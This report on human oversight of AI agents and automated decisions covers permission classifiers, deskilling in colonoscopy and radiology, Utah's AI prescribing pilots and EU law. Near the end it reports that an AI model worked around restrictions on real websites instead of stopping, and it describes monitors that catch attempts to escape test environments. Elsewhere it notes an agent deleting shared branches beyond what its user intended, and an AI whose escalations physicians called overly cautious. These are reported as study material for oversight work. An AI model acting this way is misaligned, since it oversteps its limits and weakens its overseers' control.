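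The whole difference between the modes could come from looking only at flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which do serious harm. If the safety system flags 159 manual sessions, including all 10 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 417 auto-mode sessions, again including all 10 harmful ones, the rate is 2.4%. It might flag more auto-mode sessions because the classifier's blocks trigger flags on harmless ones. Auto mode would then look more than twice as safe without preventing any harm. Anthropic doesn't give the rate of harm among all sessions, which would show whether something like this happened.

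The evidence makes a good case that the automatic check is better than a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts. It doesn't show that the check is better than an engineer who reads carefully, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. The March article calls replacing careful manual approval with the classifier "arguably a regression", and in the August announcement Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

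A company could compare manual and automatic approval itself by assigning sessions to each at random. It would have to measure more than the number of blocked commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of each action, automated review and rules that users write in plain language. It measures whether the agent completes the required actions, how much overreach each method blocks, how many prompts people get and how much time they spend on them.

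### Five places for a person

If nobody can approve 300 actions carefully, the insurer can still involve its engineer at several other points in the workflow. The table shows these points for the task of merging customer records.

| What the person decides | Example | Decisions per task | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | Which records count as duplicates | One | The agent pursues the right goal in a harmful way |
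| The plan | Back up the data, test on a copy, then merge | One or two | The agent departs from the plan |
| The limits | No access to payment details | None, once the limits are in place | The agent does damage within the limits |
| Irreversible steps | Deleting the old records for good | A few | Nobody realises that a step is irreversible |
| The finished work | A sample of the merged records | One | The damage has already happened |

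The engineer is most likely to have information the agent lacks when she sets the goal. For example, she may know that two customers with the same name and address are a father and son. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of only asking about single actions later. Vague requests cause a lot of trouble. One of Anthropic's users asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. A clear goal should also make the automatic check more accurate, because the classifier has to infer less about what the user agreed to.

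In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes but normally can't edit anything until the user approves. The user can then check each edit or leave the rest to auto mode. Reading a plan might take the engineer ten minutes. But an agent can settle important questions before anyone reads its plan, as happened with the analysts who sided with the agent on 86% of their choices of method. The engineer can judge the plan better if she decides what matters to her before reading it.

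Of the five, only limits work without anyone spotting a problem during the task. If the agent has no access to payment details, it can't leak them, even if the engineer is tired and the classifier misses something. A user can tell Claude Code in conversation not to publish anything, and the classifier will enforce that, but the instruction can disappear when the system condenses a long conversation to save space. A written deny-rule, however, stays in force in every mode. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes isolating the agent from the rest of the computer as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs.

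By default, agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, can read files and edit those in the user's project without asking. They need confirmation each time they submit a computation to run, and before they write anywhere else in the user's home folder, where a change could alter their own permissions.

Asking people to approve only irreversible steps gives them time to review each one carefully. If the insurer's task has three such steps, the engineer can spend ten minutes on each and still finish sooner than if she had clicked through 300 prompts at ten seconds each. The system has to recognise which steps are irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action, because this can differ between two commands of the same type. The insurer can also make some steps reversible. With a full backup,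 a bad merge takes an afternoon to fix, so the engineer can check it afterwards, but a backup can't undo an email the agent has sent to 4,000 customers.

Checking the finished work catches mistakes that nobody foresaw, but it can miss what the agent did along the way. For example, the merged records may be correct even though the agent gave itself access to another database to produce them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* therefore recommends reviewing an agent's actions separately from its code. Only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited those actions.

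Suppose the engineer spends 10 minutes on the goal, 10 on the plan, 30 on the irreversible steps and 30 on a sample of the results and the log. That makes 80 minutes, half an hour more than clicking through every prompt. If next year's agent takes 3,000 actions on a bigger version of the task, clicking through every prompt would take more than eight hours. The goal and the plan might still take 20 minutes, and she would need more time mainly if there were also more irreversible steps.

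## Can people still judge well when the model does most of the work?

An engineer who approves only an agent's irreversible steps has to know the database well enough to recognise a bad step. If agents have written all her scripts for two years, she may no longer know it that well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Designers who see the operator as unreliable try to automate the operator's work, but leave the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator still has to do these tasks, which are the hardest, but loses the everyday practice that used to prepare for them.

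Bainbridge gives the example of taking over a plant by hand. An experienced operator brings it to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may have become a beginner again. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Similarly, an insurer that uses its model to decide all the easy claims leaves its handlers with the difficult ones, and they no longer see the ordinary invoices that taught them what a genuine one looks like.

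People can end up judging a model's work poorly for several reasons. Their attention can fade within an hour when almost nothing goes wrong, their skill can decay over months or years without practice, and newcomers may never acquire the skill. A break can restore attention but won't teach a newcomer the skill, so an organisation needs to know which problem it has.

### Missing what the AI misses

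Bainbridge cites experiments, published by Mackworth in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display they're watching. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Anthropic's testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which may be another example of fading attention.

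Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is also a kind of alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. This shows that readers relied on the marks, but because the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, the study can't show how often this happens in a clinic or what effect the rarity of errors has. Radiologists who rely on the marks in this way may still find more cancers overall, as they did in the MASAI trial.

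Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The supposed AI was wrong on 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product would be. But if experience protects readers this much, losing it could do real harm.

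### Colonoscopies on the days without AI

The best-known evidence that skill decays comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the doctors did without it. The appointment date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors continued to work both with and without it. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

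In the three months before the AI arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

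The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The clinic with the highest detection rate beforehand also had the largest fall, as one would expect if its earlier rate had been partly luck.

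On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. Hurried work or a change in patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. So could lost skill, if the AI made up for only part of it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a trial comparing only the days with and without AI would have shown an improvement from 22.4% to 25.3%. Some of the benefit measured in earlier trials may therefore come from doctors doing worse without AI than they used to.

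Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. The researchers suspect the doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI. If so, the study may have measured a drop in attention more than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

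| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results afterwards differed significantly from those before. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because the three of them with the lowest detection rates at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

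Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may wear off after doctors stop using AI, but that would be little help to a hospital that intends to keep using it. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall, so the doctors there may mainly have missed small growths.

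The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Among the less experienced doctors, growing experience could have hidden a loss. Sánchez considers the Polish finding an early signal, which seems right for the evidence as a whole.

The decay of skills is clearer in accounting, where software had done the work for much longer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

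### People who never learned the work

The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge wrote that these systems were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

Scientific American also reports a randomised trial by Anthropic on how AI help affects learning. The 52 software engineers all did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The average score was 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which they would need to do when reviewing an agent's work. But the trial covered a single task, so it can't show the effects of working with AI for years.

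The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a trial in which law students did better. Those who used AI early in their work performed better later, even without it, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps AI helps beginners when it gives them a clearer grasp of the material and harms them when it does the part they needed to practise. Neither trial tested that explanation.

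Some newcomers may not get the chance to learn on the job at all. Two thirds of the companies that Anthropic interviewed had reduced hiring because of AI, according to a Chinese account of the study, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring at Anthropic. A company that hires few juniors now may struggle to find experienced reviewers in ten years.

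### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. A user has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, judging its steps and foreseeing their consequences. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Each shortcut gives her less practice in judging the agent's work.

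Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. Suppose a tired user approves a confident summary that she would have questioned in the morning. If training counts her approval as a success, the next model may write even more confident summaries, which people will question even less. This mechanism is possible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

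The paper proposes changes for developers and organisations. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask them at important steps what assumption their approval depends on. An agent could also present finished work for review as a whole, after software has checked everything that needs no judgement. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and make sure the person overseeing an agent doesn't benefit from approving its work.

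Companies could also stop rewarding people for how much they approve. Huxiu reports that at one company Anthropic interviewed, some reviewers finished a document in two minutes with an AI tool, while others still took more than ten. Managers considered handing out gift cards to speed people up, but this would also reward reviewers who had stopped reading the documents.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as it works. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is hard, but not why people would get worse at it over time. Their evidence for that decline comes partly from users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Neither measures whether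 people oversee agents less well after months of practice.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Some skills may not be worth keeping once a machine is reliable. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, but few delivery firms would pay drivers to practise with paper maps. Bainbridge accepts this for some plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically when something fails. If a failure unfolds within seconds, a person can't work out what is happening in time, so only a reliable automatic response will help.

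Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients unaided and 32% with AI, and the AI is unavailable on 5% of days. If their unaided rate drops to 22% through lack of practice, the clinic misses adenomas in an extra 0.3 patients per 100, since the six-point loss applies to only one patient in 20. Turning the AI off one day in ten for practice would mean missing adenomas in about 0.4 more patients per 100, so the clinic would find adenomas in slightly more patients if it let the skill lapse.

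However, this assumes that doctors who are out of practice still find adenomas in 32% of patients when they use AI. The software can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor has to steer the camera and inspect the bowel properly. If lost skill lowered the rate with AI by one percentage point, the clinic would miss adenomas in almost one more patient per 100, and the practice days would be worthwhile.

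People can therefore safely lose a skill if the machine works equally well without that skill, they can still notice failures, and the work can wait or stop when the machine fails. An insurer's handlers don't need to stay fast at copying figures from invoices, because an outage is obvious and the claims can wait until tomorrow. But if the model starts accepting forged invoices, only someone who still knows what a genuine invoice looks like will notice. The insurer could have a small audit team keep up that skill instead of every handler.

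### Planting errors

Warning people about the danger is the easiest remedy, but it may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped a little.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Suppose an insurer's claims handler reviews 200 claims a day and one in 1,000 contains a real error, an average of one every five days. If the insurer adds four claims with planted errors each day, errors become about 20 times as common, which gives him more reason to look. After 20 days he has seen 80 planted errors. If he caught 60, his detection rate is 75%, with a standard error of about five points.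 When he misses one, the insurer could give him a break or retrain him.

The planted claims take up 2% of his reviewing time. Someone also has to invent convincing ones and make sure the insurer never pays them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results in performance reviews.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Handlers who know that the insurer planted the errors may not blame the model, but they could become too suspicious, like the players who blocked safe commands in the browser game. So the insurer should also count the valid claims that handlers reject. Neither paper reports a trial of whether planted errors make people better reviewers.

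### Working without the model

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't practical. Operators may welcome the chance to practice. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

Regular unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. In the Polish study, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If their skill really declined, that practice didn't prevent it. They may have lacked feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on how well it works. An insurer could provide both by giving handlers old claims whose outcomes it knows. This takes staff time, but mistakes don't harm customers.

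Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well people work without AI, but says nobody knows how often to run them or how small a decline they could detect. A clinic would need about 415 unaided colonoscopies in each period for a fall from 28% to 22% to be twice its standard error. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before AI, so one doctor would need about two and a half years to do 415. Such checks could reveal a decline across a large clinic, but rarely in one person. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American there was no established solution to the loss of skill.

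### Shorter spells of review

Breaks and rotation address fading attention but reduce the number of cases people can review. A handler who reviews 30 claims an hour for six hours gets through 180. If he alternates half-hours of reviewing with phone calls, he gets through 90, so the insurer must find a second reviewer or send him half as many claims. Reading claims is more varied than watching a dial, so people may stay attentive for longer than half an hour. The insurer could test this by comparing how many planted errors handlers catch early and late in a session.

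Rotation takes more time when the reviewer needs to know what has happened so far. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who takes over an agent three hours into a task may also need 15 to 30 minutes. With four handovers a day, that would add one to two hours of work.

### Reviewing drafts with a senior colleague

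At one law firm in Anthropic's interviews, AI could write first drafts of some documents, so junior lawyers no longer had to write them from scratch. But someone who has never written such a document may not be able to tell whether the AI's draft is any good. Huxiu reports that the firm now trains juniors by having them review and revise the AI's drafts with senior lawyers.

This gives juniors practice in finding errors, the skill in which the engineers who used AI did worst. It also takes up senior lawyers' time. Suppose a junior used to spend six hours on a draft and a senior spent one hour correcting it. If they now spend two hours each reviewing an AI draft together, the total falls from seven hours to four, but the senior's share doubles. A busy firm may be tempted to let the senior review the draft alone.

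The firm's account doesn't show whether the juniors are learning to judge drafts. They may just be watching the senior find the mistakes, so it would help if they marked up each draft before the senior does. Every few months, the firm could also give them a draft with known mistakes and compare what they find with what juniors who still write their own drafts find.

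## When should human checks be loosened, and when put back?

Checking everything a model does takes time and wears down people's attention, so organisations usually want to check less once a model has done well for a while. They often loosen the checks in four stages. First, the model processes real cases but nobody acts on its answers, and staff compare them with what people decided. Next, a person approves every output before it takes effect. Then outputs take effect immediately and a person reviews them all afterwards. Finally, people review only a sample.

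A wrong answer harms nobody in the silent stage, and in the approval stage it does harm only if the reviewer misses it. When review happens afterwards, a mistake stands until someone finds it, and when reviewers check only a sample, they never see most of the mistakes. Staff don't see the model's answers in the silent stage, so an organisation still has to measure how they respond to them in the approval stage.

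### Acne treatment without a doctor's visit

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI prescribes only treatments that go on the skin, and clinicians handle anything else. Utah already had a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines.

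The stages for Nolla come from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), and those for Doctronic from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Stage | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently | First 250 patients, by one physician |
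| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Sampling | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 5–10% each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Nolla can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Doctronic's agreement names similar measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figures for them.

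### What a hundred clean cases show

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the AI gets each case wrong with probability p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. This limit is 2.95% for 100 cases and in general is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 cases without an error, it is about 0.6%. An AI that makes a mistake with one patient in 34 would still have about a 5% chance of completing the first stage without an error.

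If physicians would agree with the AI on only 93% of cases in the long run, it would still meet Nolla's target of 95% agreement in about 29% of 100-case samples. A result of exactly 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. The second stage gives a much better estimate, but by then patients are receiving prescriptions that no physician has seen.

The target of no serious adverse events has the same limits, and it also depends on timing. If a reaction takes six weeks to appear, a four-week first stage could end before anyone has it.

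### When the arithmetic is too optimistic

The 3/n rule assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only half, finding none in 100 cases leaves an upper limit of about 6%. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked, the limit is about 22%. Using two physicians, as Nolla does, lowers the limit. If each catches half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch three quarters, and the limit is about 4%.

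Physicians may also disagree about what counts as an error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's approvals in the first five months. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the request. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target on the first figure and meet it on the second, so a target needs a definition of agreement as well as a number.

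A target for agreement with physicians can even be almost impossible to meet. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. Suppose two physicians disagree on 9% of yes-or-no decisions. In each of those cases the AI must disagree with one of them, so its average agreement with a single physician can't exceed 95.5%. An AI that missed a 95% target might then be no worse than the physicians.

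The rule also assumes that later cases will resemble earlier ones. If Doctronic's first 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 medicines, there would be little more than one patient per medicine. A clean record would then be some evidence about the average renewal but almost none about any one drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would be a far better test. It also cites state data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests that patients made from January to September. In 3/n, n is the number of decisions that physicians reviewed, which may be much smaller than the number of requests.

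Finally, the model has to stay the same. Doctronic's AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but it could mean up to nine more approvals per 100 requests, of a kind the AI used to decline. The 91% agreement on its earlier approvals doesn't cover those.

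### How low the limit has to be

The American College of Physicians objects to any AI that renews prescriptions without a physician's review at the time. In a letter about the Doctronic pilot, it argues that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because physicians still had to approve every refill, but News From The States reports that the state may change or cancel the pilot if the AI misses its safety benchmarks.

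The College's objection is stronger for some medicines than for others. Reviewing a case a week later is probably soon enough for most acne creams. But Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, and wrongly renewing one of these could do serious harm within that week. An upper limit of 0.6% might be acceptable for the creams but far too high for the blood thinners. A state or hospital could loosen the checks medicine by medicine, and keep requiring advance approval for those where a mistake is hard to reverse.

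The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that, in the reports Utah received during the pilot's first three months, Doctronic classed its disagreements with clinicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Grading disagreements by risk is more useful than reporting an agreement rate alone, because one dangerous approval matters more than ten unnecessary questions. The company assigned these grades itself, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

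### Why small samples miss errors

Suppose Nolla reaches the last stage and issues 200 prescriptions a month, and a physician reviews 20 of them. If each prescription has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that each month's sample contains an error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. On average, the first error would appear in a sample after five and a half months.

| Cases reviewed | Chance of at least one error if 0.1% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
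| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the percentage. A 10% sample gives strong evidence if a company issues 10,000 prescriptions a month, but weak evidence if it issues 200. Doctronic's agreement requires physicians to review all renewals for the 1,000 patients in its second phase, while Fierce Healthcare says reviewers check 10% of cases in that phase. If the reviewers found no errors, 1,000 reviews would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.3%, but 100 would put it at 3%.

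Choosing cases by risk makes a small sample more likely to include an error. Suppose that of 1,000 decisions a month, 100 are risky and contain 8 errors, while the other 900 contain 2. Twenty cases picked at random have an 18% chance of including an error, but 20 picked from the risky group have an 84% chance. However, reviewers who check only risky cases won't notice if the supposedly safe group gets worse. Checking 15 risky cases and 5 of the others covers both groups and still has about a 74% chance of including an error.

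Nolla plans to review every escalation and side effect, which is a targeted sample of this kind. It works best for cases where the AI was unsure or the patient complained. A random sample is still needed to catch prescriptions where the AI was confident but wrong and the patient had no obvious reaction.

Outcomes can reveal problems that reviewers don't recognise. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. This covers every patient instead of a tenth of them, but acne can persist on the right treatment and clear up on the wrong one. Suppose the right treatment fails in 30% of patients and the wrong one in 60%. If 1% of patients get the wrong treatment, the overall failure rate is 30.3%, too small a rise to notice. If a faulty update increases the share of patients getting the wrong treatment to 20%, the failure rate reaches 36%. Among 500 patients,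 the difference from 30% is about three standard errors. The check-ins would therefore catch a large fault quickly, but reviewers would still be needed to find rare mistakes.

### Forecasts that the weather checks

Hurricane forecasters get much better outcome data. If a model predicts where a storm will be in three days, anyone can measure three days later how far off it was. The measurement doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement and, unlike the outcomes in bail cases, it is available whether or not forecasters followed the model. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a report each year on the accuracy of its own forecasts and of the models it uses.

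Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science operations officer, told the National Weather Service that the Center tested AI weather models with its partners before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters began to use the models as guidance during the 2025 season, as they gained experience with them.

Google DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts of the 2025 Atlantic season, followed by the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The model also beat the official forecasts of storm strength at most time ranges. For Hurricane Melissa that October, NOAA, the Center's parent agency, rated DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones, which were better than nearly all other models. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow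 away the competition* (2026) reports that in 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones and those of all other public models across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

Forecasters can consult the AI before they issue the official forecast, so comparing that forecast with the AI's does not compare people working alone with an AI working alone. On average, their track forecasts in 2026 would have been better if they had copied the AI's, and the people in the hotel-review experiment would also have done better by copying the AI. That is a good reason to give the model more weight when forecasting track.

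The case for leaving forecasts of storm strength to the model is weaker. The National Hurricane Center found that in 2025 its forecasters predicted rapid intensification, when a storm suddenly strengthens, better than the models did. Forecasters still write the official forecast, and The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* describes how they allow for each model's biases.

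Even this record is shorter than it looks. The 2025 Atlantic season had 13 tropical storms. The Center issues many forecasts for each storm, but a model that misjudges the surrounding winds may get them all wrong in the same way. If a model made no serious mistake on any of the 13 storms, the upper limit on its rate of serious mistakes would still be about 21% per storm.

### What should bring the checks back

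Before an organisation loosens a check, it should decide what would make it restore that check. Otherwise it will have to decide after something has gone wrong, when the people who benefit from the faster process have a reason to call the problem a one-off. A service like Nolla's could use these triggers.

| Trigger | Example | Check to restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model version | The company retrains the AI | Approval of cases where the old and new versions disagree |
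| Changed cases | The service opens to 13-year-olds | Approval for the new group only |
| More errors than usual | Four or more in a monthly sample of 100 | Review of every case |
| One severe error | A prescription puts a patient in hospital | Approval of every case, or a halt, until someone finds the cause |

A new version has no record of its own, so strictly n in 3/n goes back to zero. The company can quickly rebuild part of the record by running the new version on old cases. If its answers differ from the old version's in 30 of 500 cases, physicians can concentrate on those 30. They should also check some of the other 470, because both versions may make the same mistake.

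The AI also needs a separate record with each new group of patients before the company loosens human checks for that group. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over. A clean record with adults wouldn't show how well the AI does with teenagers, but the company could bring back human approval of prescriptions for teenagers only.

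The threshold for errors has to allow for chance. If the usual error rate is 1%, a monthly sample of 100 will contain four or more errors about 2% of the time, so a threshold of four will produce a false alarm roughly once every four and a half years. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of detecting the rise in the first month is 74%. With a monthly sample of 20 and a threshold of two, false alarms are about as rare, but that chance falls to 26%.

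A rare severe error needs a different rule, because waiting for a second one could do too much harm. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Suspending access for all of them makes sense when nobody yet knows how many share the fault. The suspension was also stricter than bringing back human approval, because a model without internet access can't submit anything to a real website, even with a reviewer's approval.

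Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower check. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, alerts a person, and ends the task so that the agent can't try another way. Anthropic also searched the records of recent evaluations for earlier escapes. It found none in the evaluations run inside its protected environment, though models had made use of several configuration mistakes. An organisation that restores a check should search its own records too, because the case that triggered the change may not have been the first.

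Checks can also come back for only part of a service. Utah removed one drug from Doctronic's list and added outside validation of the company's data, while the rest of the pilot continued.

Restoring a check requires enough people to do it. If Nolla issued 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians reviewed 10%, returning to full approval would increase their reviews from 200 a month to 2,000. The physicians might also be out of practice. A company without enough reviewers available could limit new prescriptions to the number its reviewers can examine carefully, and tell the other patients to see a doctor or wait.

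## What does the law require of the person, and who answers for a mistake?

Some laws stop an organisation from loosening its checks, however well its model has performed. In the EU, people must be able to oversee certain AI systems, and a company generally can't leave decisions that seriously affect someone entirely to a machine. In California, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a clinician makes that decision.

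### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act has special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices. A bank's credit model is therefore high-risk, while a pet insurer's claims model probably isn't.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as of 27 July 2026, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. Oversight is meant to deal mainly with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025)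 lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells a credit model might have to build in a stop button and a screen that explains the score. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank that buys the model to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The bank must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system on them.

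Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. A bank could let the model decide while someone monitors it and can step in, as long as that suits the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

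These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to meet Article 14. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

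### When a score is already the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22, as worded when the EU's Court of Justice applied it in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

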